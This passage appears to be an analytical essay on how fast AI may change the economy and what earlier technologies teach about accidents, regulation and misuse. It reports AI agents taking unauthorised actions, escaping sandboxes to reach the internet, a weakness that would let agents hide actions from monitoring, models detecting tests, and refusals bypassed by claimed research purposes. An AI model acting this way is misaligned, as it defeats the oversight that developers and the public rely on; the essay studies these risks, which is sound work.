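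An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose half the computing used in training goes to processes that AI can improve and half to processes that it can't. Even if AI reduces the first half to nothing, training still needs half as much computing as before, for the same reason that output only doubled in the two-task example. Some ways of saving computing also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

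Fast progress doesn't show that AI self-improvement is sustaining itself, because developers may simply be hiring more people and buying more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is above 1 when each improvement leads to further improvement greater than itself. This number can stay below 1 even while progress is rapid. It can also pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, so anyone who waits for a visible acceleration may notice the change late.

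Self-sustaining progress in AI research wouldn't necessarily spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI from the broad ones that raise output elsewhere. A computer can quickly check whether a new training method is faster, so AI might become extremely good at finding such methods but improve much more slowly at running a hospital. Progress could still spread because AI companies can spend their growing revenue on more chips and data. But explosive growth would also require AI to take over most of the work outside AI research.

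## How quickly such a change could come

Even if AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, the change could take ten years or a hundred. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says AI may be as transformative as electricity or the industrial revolutions. But he rejects the claim that this will happen within a year or two, and expects it to take decades.

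### Steam and electric motors

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam power added about 0.02 percentage points or less to the yearly growth of output per worker in Britain before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after the patent.

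Crafts used *growth accounting*, which weights the growth of each input by its share of the economy. An input can grow fast and still add little if it is a tiny part of the economy, as steam was for decades. Early engines burned so much coal that many mill owners did better with water wheels. Steam had its largest effect only after engineers developed more efficient high-pressure engines.

Electricity was slow for a different reason. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories saw no large gain in productivity until the 1920s, as the economist Paul David describes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Owners had to put the machines where the shaft could reach them, even if that was a bad place for the work. At first, many owners replaced the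 engine with a large electric motor and left everything else as it was, which saved some power but changed little about how people worked.

The big gains came once each machine had its own electric motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them all on one floor and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building, new training and much trial and error, and owners whose old plants still ran had good reason to wait. Electric motors' share of the mechanical power in American factories rose from under 5% in 1899 to about half roughly twenty years later.

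Steam took a long time to affect the economy mainly because the engines had to improve, and AI is improving very quickly. But electricity was slow mainly because factories had to change, and better motors could only partly speed that up. If AI is more like electricity, rapid technical progress won't necessarily bring rapid change.

### AI as a normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, expect AI to spread much as electricity did. They don't use "normal" to mean minor, since they call electricity and the internet normal too. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that institutions will shape its effects as they shaped those of earlier technologies. They distinguish four stages between a discovery and its effect on society, which also fit the history of the electric motor:

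| Stage | What happens | With AI | With electric motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models | The first practical motors |
| Innovation | Companies turn it into products | A coding assistant | A motor designed to drive one machine |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use it | A programmer starts using the assistant | A factory owner buys the motors |
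| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, habits and laws may have to change | Software companies reorganise their work | Factories rebuild around the motors |

Each stage has its own speed limits, so progress can be very fast at the first stage and slow at the last.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the limits are strictest where mistakes do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the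 tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

Adoption in everyday work has also been slower than it looks. In one study, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. Only 20% of adults had a personal computer three years after the first mass-market models, but computers cost far more than chatbots, and their buyers may have used them for more hours.

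People can be slow to use AI even after it is released, a problem that a September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology* summarises as "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

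Because the thesis is about the later stages, they say that no one should believe it more after a disappointing new model or less after a breakthrough. This is consistent, but it means that the results people argue about most can hardly count against the thesis. A rapid change in how most organisations work would count against it.

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be mistaken, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI. They don't expect such a loop to lead to superintelligence, because they think the main limits lie outside the AI system, where a better design can't remove them. They don't appear to have revised the thesis since. *At a glance* lists their main essays up to August 2026, and they don't describe any of the newer ones as a revision. Those essays apply the thesis to fields such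 as law and software engineering.

### Reasons to expect a faster change

A company can start using an AI model on the day it comes out, whereas a factory owner switching to electricity in 1900 had to buy motors, wait for delivery and perhaps put up a new building. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) argues that AI could therefore raise productivity much sooner than steam or electricity did. It notes that ChatGPT gained over 100 million users within two months of its launch.

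This is weak evidence, since many of those people were only trying it out. According to the guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, ChatGPT had grown only to about 200 million users a year later. But by February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week, and they concluded that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Its spread has been very uneven, with over half the population using AI in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

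Adoption of AI can lag far behind its ability. In a test on confidentiality agreements, an AI system took 26 seconds to do what took experienced lawyers 92 minutes on average, and it was more accurate (94% against 85%). Yet Fang and colleagues, who give this example, describe law firms as only beginning to use such tools.

A better argument is that AI can do some of the work of installing AI. A coding agent can connect a model to a company's old databases, rewrite its outdated software and draft instructions for its staff. This could shorten the kind of delay that held back electricity, when owners had to work out for themselves how to redesign their factories around electric motors.

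But people still do a lot of this work. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere use its models. Some delays also have little to do with technical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan's guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. An AI agent might write the new software quickly, but it couldn't make everyone involved agree on who pays and when to switch over.

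New companies could avoid some of these delays because they have no old system to replace. Mounk suggests that firms built around AI from the start might let it make many of the judgements that existing firms leave to people. If such firms undercut their rivals, AI could transform an industry without the older firms reorganising. The new firms would still face the same courts, regulators and customers.

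Bengio and colleagues also report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. Electric motors could spread only as fast as companies built power stations and wires, whereas AI companies are building much of what they need ahead of demand. This makes a shortage of computing power less likely to hold back adoption, but the demand may not come. Many investors in Britain's railways lost money in the 1840s, although the country still got the railways.

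### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. On one version of the question, the share answering yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms will be using AI by early 2031. If it instead grows by the same proportion each month, half will be using AI by the spring of 2029. Either would be faster than the spread of electric motors, but the comparison is rough because a firm can count as an AI user even if it uses very little, while the figures for motors measure the share of power they supplied.

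Developers' revenue has grown much faster than the share of firms using AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times. It roughly doubled while the share of firms using AI grew by about a fifth. Revenue can grow faster than that share because existing customers can spend more, and many individuals pay for AI too. Revenue is a good sign that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from it.

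McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* suggests that many firms have yet to see a gain. The share reporting any effect on profit was 37%, close to the year before. Profits from AI can still grow if the firms in that 37% are gaining more than before, as they may be. Still, David's history suggests we should expect something like this at an early stage, since most factories at first bought a motor but kept the shafts and belts.

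Programming offers the best evidence of what comes next, because AI has spread fastest there. Narayanan told Mounk that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. He divides software work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking it and being accountable for it. If AI did the writing instantly and nothing else changed, a project would still take about two thirds as long as before. In practice, he says, the other two parts now take longer, which uses up the time saved.

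Mounk replied that AI might learn to do the other parts within three to ten years. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show whether it will, since it describes what today's systems do. The number of jobs is also a poor measure of how much an industry has changed. If people want far more software when it is cheaper, companies could hire more engineers even as the work changes completely.

### Acemoglu's estimate

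In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He meant *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His calculation multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on by the average saving on those tasks:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

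The 4.6% comes from assuming that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within the decade.

Both inputs could turn out to be much too low. If firms used AI for all of that 20% and saved 30% on each task, the gain would be 6%. Acemoglu took his estimate of the savings from early experiments with AI assistants, run before agents could do hours of programming without help. But those experiments mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He thought harder tasks would bring smaller savings, which would lower his estimate of the gain to about 0.53%.

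National statistics don't yet show a large effect. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan report the journalist Derek Thompson's view that American economic growth had been average, that unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval by then. It can't confirm Acemoglu's estimate, which works out to about 0.07% a year, because productivity growth varies by much more than that from year to year. Even an effect five times as large would be hard to see.

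AI could have a small effect in its first decade and still match the Industrial Revolution later. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07% a year for AI is more than three times what Crafts estimates steam added to yearly productivity growth before 1830, though the two economists measured slightly different things. We would expect slow early growth if AI turned out like steam, but also if its effect stayed small.

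### What forecasters expect

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert thought it as likely to come before 2050 as after. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, gave a median date of 2047.

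The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%. They would think AGI more likely than not only by some later year.

The AI Futures Project, best known for the very rapid progress scenario AI 2027, expects change to come much faster. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's 2025 reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, predicts that AI will begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, or between about 2027 and 2035. The group thinks this will make AI capable enough to overcome the limits that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

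| Source | What it forecasts | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 | AGI exists before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | AI enters a loop of recursive self-improvement | About 2027 to 2035 | None |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | AI transforms the economy and society | Over decades | None, but they are less confident if AI can improve itself |

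The first two forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. AI might become excellent at AI research while still being a mediocre lawyer or therapist, which would satisfy the second forecast but not the first. They also disagree about what will happen. The AI Futures Project expects the loop to lead to extremely capable AI, so it would be surprised if AGI took another 15 years.

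Neither of these forecasts gives a date for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which would also require people to use the AI widely. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about how long this would take. Very capable AI could shorten every later stage if it can redesign companies, persuade regulators and build robots, but it may not shorten them much if they depend mostly on people agreeing and learning.

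A little evidence suggests that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published predictions about AI up to 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan's guide calls his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says his predictions about society were mostly wrong, as he conceded. One person's record can't prove much, but it is a reason to trust forecasts of what AI can do more than forecasts of how society will respond.

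### Why speed matters for risk

A faster change leaves less time to notice and fix problems. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it took California until September 2025 to pass SB 53, a fairly mild law requiring AI companies to be more open about safety. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* uses this delay to criticise the head of Anthropic, who expected very powerful AI within a year or two but wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later. If a mild law took nearly three years, stricter ones are unlikely to follow within a year.

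METR's time horizons grew roughly 360-fold in that time, between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and GPT-5, which came out the month before California passed its law. The delay was partly due to disagreement, not just slow procedures, since California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A faster change leaves less time to resolve such disagreements.

The right policies also depend on how fast the change comes. Narayanan told Mounk that if AI transformed work within a year or two, ordinary measures such as helping people retrain would be too slow, and governments could only prepare for mass unemployment. If the change takes decades, he thinks ordinary measures can work. But a slow change helps only if people use the time to respond. By his account, social media had massive effects on society for well over a decade before researchers and governments responded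 properly.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a test of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies. It probably is if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, but probably not if AI overwhelms them within months. The test is a useful way to think about the question but a poor warning, because it would reveal a break from the pattern only once institutions were already failing to cope.

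Slow adoption offers some protection against an AI system's mistakes, since a hospital that doesn't use the system can't be harmed by them. It protects much less against misuse. As Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Defenders often have to go through that process, so a power company may need years to replace old control software or approve a new AI tool for finding security flaws, while a criminal can try a new model the day it comes out.

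## What earlier technologies show about accidents and safety

Steam engines and factories spread slowly enough for people to see the harm they did, yet people often took decades to reduce it. Some of the harm came from sudden accidents, but much of it built up gradually.

### Low wages and dirty air

In Britain, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage (what a wage can buy) rose by only 12%. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of England's industrial workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%. Someone who started work at ten in 1790 was 60 before wages began to rise much.

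Allen thinks this delay in wage growth was part of how industrial growth worked. New machines made capital more valuable, so the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%. Owners reinvested their profits, and wages rose once there was enough capital for each worker. Other historians blame bad harvests, the wars with Napoleon and tariffs on grain, which would make the delay partly bad luck.

Clark believes wages grew faster than this and output more slowly, so workers gained most from the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output, but finds that their share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers bought became more expensive relative to the things they made. The delay may have happened more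 than once, since Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that average real wages in Britain and America have also been flat since about 1970.

Industrial towns were also unhealthy. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. These averages understate typical lifespans because many of the dead were small children, and fast-growing towns had many young children, but the difference was still very large.

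Coal smoke did harm for even longer. The writer John Evelyn complained about London's smoke in 1661, but Parliament did not pass the Clean Air Act until 1956. The act followed a smog in December 1952 that killed about 4,000 people by the official estimate and up to 12,000 by later ones. In ordinary years nobody could say which deaths the smoke had caused, but so many people died within days of the smog that the link was obvious.

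### Exploding boilers

Boilers on American steamboats sometimes burst. After an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, Congress considered a ban on high-pressure boilers but didn't pass one. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and five other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these laws achieved little because each applied only to travel within one state. Congress finally passed a law in 1838, a few months after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people.

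The U.S. law requiring inspections of boat boilers was weak. Inspectors could have no stake in the manufacture of engines or boilers, but boat owners paid them $5 for each inspection, which was their only income from the job. The law didn't specify what inspectors should check. It treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners couldn't have paid damages.

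In 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a stricter steamboat law. Government inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and checked that each boat had a safety valve locked in a case so the crew couldn't tamper with it. The law barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamboat until it complied.

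Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how often boilers exploded on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries, for each mile that a passenger or crew member travelled. Averaging their yearly rates gives these figures:

| Years | Federal law | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
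| 1825–1838 | None until July 1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852 | First law | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | Second law | 2 | 28 |

Travel became safer after both laws, but it was already getting safer before the first one. After allowing for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 law and a clear effect of the 1852 law. From 1853 to 1860, there were on average 63% fewer explosions per mile than expected from the earlier trend.

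Some of that drop may have had other causes. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that supplied the boiler with water ran off the main shaft, so when the boat stopped, the pump stopped too, but the fire kept burning. The water level fell and the exposed metal overheated. Just before 1852, many boats got a new kind of pump that kept working at the dock. The paper is also a first draft and has only eight years of data after the second law.

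Research helped too, though slowly. Many people believed that water in a boiler broke down into oxygen and hydrogen, which then exploded. After a disaster in 1830 killed about 60 people, the government paid the Franklin Institute to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers and disproved the theory, but the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report. Confusion lasted until at least 1848. In 1849, the government issued 10,000 copies of a new report summarising the findings. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the government's rules.

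Deaths rose even as boilers became safer. By one estimate, deaths per mile fell by 85% between the late 1820s and the late 1850s, but people travelled 30 times as far, so deaths rose from about 18 a year to about 80. Similarly, an AI agent that fails less often can do more total harm if it is used much more.

### Air crashes and false alarms

Aviation has a better system for learning from accidents. Under international rules, countries investigate serious accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. If an investigation finds a fault in an aircraft, regulators can require every airline that flies that type to fix it.

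Airlines also learn from accidents that nearly happened. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the United States introduced a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system, so pilots have less reason to fear reporting their own mistakes.

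Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying had fallen from about one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts must have contributed, so investigations and reporting can't explain the whole decline.

With nuclear weapons, people have had to learn from near misses. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

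Petrov prevented harm by not trusting a machine, but he had a few minutes to think, a second source of information and a specific reason for doubt. Someone approving an AI agent's hundredth command of the day may have none of these.

We also can't tell from the record of near misses how safe we were. Nobody launched a weapon in any of the false alarms we know about. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but at 95% confidence that record is consistent with a yearly chance of use as high as 3.6%. At that rate, another use within a century would be about 97% likely.

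### When people can learn from accidents

People seem to learn best from an accident when society survives it, they notice it, someone can find the cause, and they have time to fix the problem before it happens again. Boiler and aircraft accidents mostly met these conditions.

| | Survivable for society | Visible | Cause can be found | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosions | Yes | Yes | After years of research | Yes, because designs changed slowly |
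| Coal smoke | Yes | The smoke was, but most of the deaths weren't | Only roughly, for most of its history | Yes, centuries |
| Air crashes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Nuclear war | Perhaps not | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps none |

The AI incidents of 2026 were survivable, and neither published investigation of the Hugging Face attack reports that anyone was hurt. We can infer little from this about how bad a later incident could be.

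AI incidents are much harder to see than a burst boiler. Since that attack, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

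Finding the cause of an accident is easier in one respect with an AI agent than with a boiler, because the agent leaves a record of its actions and often of its reasoning, while an exploded boiler left only fragments. But investigators can still disagree about motives after reading the same records, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. The records also don't show which part of an agent's training made it act as it did. Steamboat engineers similarly knew that low water was associated with explosions but didn't know why.

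AI probably does worst on **time**, because companies replace their models every few months. A fix to the security around a model may still work for the next one, but a lesson about how one model behaves may not apply. In contrast, most western steamboats used the same basic engine by the late 1830s, so a lesson from one explosion still applied to other boats years later.

### The pauses of 2026

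OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is a recent test of whether a company can learn this way. In July it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let projects resume one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused some *reinforcement learning*, in which a model gets rewards for good results. This two-week pause covered its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

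The company also expanded its monitoring of agents, which before the attack had covered only the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that gives tools to models at or above a certain level of capability. If the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses what went wrong in June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

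On 20 September, about a month after this announcement, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and told teams of agents to try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The company said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

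The September incident shows that the first repairs were incomplete. OpenAI may also have learned something, since this time it contained the problem before disclosing it and then looked for further weaknesses itself. Outsiders can't yet tell how much safer its systems are. As of late October, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes for the weaknesses they had found.

The company has also continued to release models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It also cites employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who say that some unreleased models are more capable and harder to control.

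Anthropic has gone further in one way, by delaying work without waiting for an accident. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment and wasn't responding to an incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

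Critics say this is too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. This lack of outside verification is a serious weakness in any voluntary pause. The 1852 steamboat law worked partly because inspectors could test boilers themselves rather than rely on the owners' word.

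### Where the comparison with machines fails

The 1852 law required a locked safety valve on steam boilers because people might tamper with it. Boilers can't choose what to do, but an AI agent can look for ways around a safeguard, as OpenAI's agents did both during the attack and when the company asked them to. A safeguard that worked against one model may therefore fail against a more capable one, even if the safeguard hasn't deteriorated.

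Testing is also less reliable for some AI models than for boilers. A boiler that holds at one and a half times its normal pressure will probably hold at normal pressure the next day, but some AI models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in normal use.

Software also spreads much faster than machinery. Makrehchi notes that an AI safety incident can now spread around the world in hours rather than years. In principle, fixes can spread just as fast, whereas steamboat owners had to replace boilers one by one.

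In practice, software repairs can still be slow. During its tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they hadn't released a new version, so most users went months without the correction. The Straits Times reports that the developers released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

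### Choosing the comparison

The main question about AI accidents is whether the worst one would be survivable, and comparisons with earlier technologies can assume the answer. Someone who compares AI with electricity, which people made much safer after many fires and electrocutions, will probably conclude that we can learn by trial and error, while someone who compares it with nuclear weapons will probably conclude that this is too dangerous.

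Makrehchi tries to avoid this by comparing AI to nuclear technology in its worst risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and to earlier computing in how it spreads. He expects institutions to cope with the typical effects but perhaps not with the extreme ones. He also argues that societies eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, including nuclear weapons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a society that survived its upheavals could make this observation.

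Particular uses of AI are easier to compare with earlier technologies than AI as a whole. An agent that processes invoices is more like a boiler, since its mistakes are limited and an accountant can trace them. A system that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen is more like a nuclear weapon. It would be much easier to copy, though, because nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities. Even these comparisons require judgement, because thousands of companies might use the same invoicing agent, and a shared fault would then affect many of them.

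### What so few cases can show

Four cases can't prove that all four conditions are necessary. If each condition is either met or not, there are 16 possible combinations, and history has examples of only a few. The cases are also famous ones, remembered because the technology became much safer or a disaster nearly happened. Only the steamboat study estimates what would have happened without a law, and it covers one technology in one country.

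People can be slow to fix a dangerous technology even after it starts killing them. Congress took 28 years to get from its first steamboat bill to a law that clearly worked, and Londoners lived with coal smoke for centuries. But safety rules can still come in time to help. The 1852 law probably prevented many explosions while steamboat travel was still growing.

The difference between the two steamboat laws may be the most useful evidence for AI, because both laws covered the same machines on the same rivers. Under the first, boat owners paid the inspectors, who had no set test to perform. The second gave government inspectors the power to keep an unsafe boat out of service and a specific test, which was to fill the boiler with water. Nobody yet has an equally reliable test for AI.

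## When an accident or misuse would be a disaster

Some American states now have a legal definition of an AI catastrophe. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to a certain amount of harm in a single incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses of over $1 billion. The model must also do one of these things:

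- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. New York originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois has adopted a nearly identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

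These definitions make autonomy legally important. A cyberattack by a model counts under the second item only if nobody was meaningfully supervising the model, but help with a weapon counts even if a person closely directs the model.

Judged only by deaths and financial losses, the explosion of the steamboat Moselle, which killed 151 people, would count as a catastrophe, but Knight Capital's loss of $460 million would not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took the kinds of actions on the list, but nobody has reported harm near the threshold. The definition requires a single incident, so harm that builds up slowly doesn't count, however many people it kills. London's coal smoke might have qualified in December 1952, but not in an ordinary year.

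California and New York also require developers to report some less serious events. These include a loss of control that injures one person, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. These reports could give regulators a record of near misses like the record kept in aviation.

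Aviation has recovered from many crashes that killed more than 50 people. The fourth premise of the argument about AI risk concerns a worse kind of disaster, one that is also hard to reverse. None of these definitions accounts for recovery.

### Four conditions

An AI failure becomes a disaster in this stronger sense if four conditions hold:

1. The system can cause harm on that scale.
2. It has access to whatever it needs to cause the harm.
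3. The safeguards fail together.
4. Recovery is slow or impossible.

The NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017, which didn't involve AI, met the first three. The malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage, which is more than ten times what the state laws require. The shipping company Maersk had about 150 servers that controlled access to its network, each with a copy of the others' data as a backup. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. Maersk used that copy to rebuild most of its network in about ten days.

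Safeguards that share a weakness offer much less protection than they seem to. Suppose a system has four safeguards and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If a shared weakness also disables all of them one time in 100, the chance of total failure is just over 1%, about a hundred times as high. Adding a fifth safeguard with the same weakness would barely lower that chance, but removing the weakness would bring it back down to one in 10,000.

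### Misuse with fewer accomplices

Someone who wants to kill many people has usually needed skilled help, and any helper might tell the police. If a plot needs ten helpers and each has a 10% chance of informing, the chance that none of them does is 35%. If AI agents replace eight of the helpers, that chance rises to 81%.

Developers train models to refuse to help with misuse, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past these safeguards by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and an attacker can run such a model privately, where nobody can cut off their access.

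In November 2025 an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models for 80–90% of the work in a computer intrusion, with people involved only at critical decisions. If the attackers were limited only by their own time, they could carry out five to ten times as many intrusions this way.

**Biological weapons** are harder to make and use because an attacker needs equipment and regulated materials as well as information, and has to carry out difficult procedures. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the 1990s failed.

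The best evidence on laboratory work partly supports this objection. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that modelled parts of laboratory work with viruses. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the AI group did make modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

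The trial's result is very uncertain because so few people finished. If the groups were about the same size, the percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. At 95% confidence, the result is consistent with AI help doing anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to nearly tripling it.

AI helps much more with biology done on a computer, and so far it seems to be better at explaining what to do than at helping people do it. In a 2026 study described in the same review, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology procedures.

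This difference may shrink. The trial used models from mid-2025, and some AI agents can already operate laboratory equipment. We also can't tell from the trial how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills but may need less advice.

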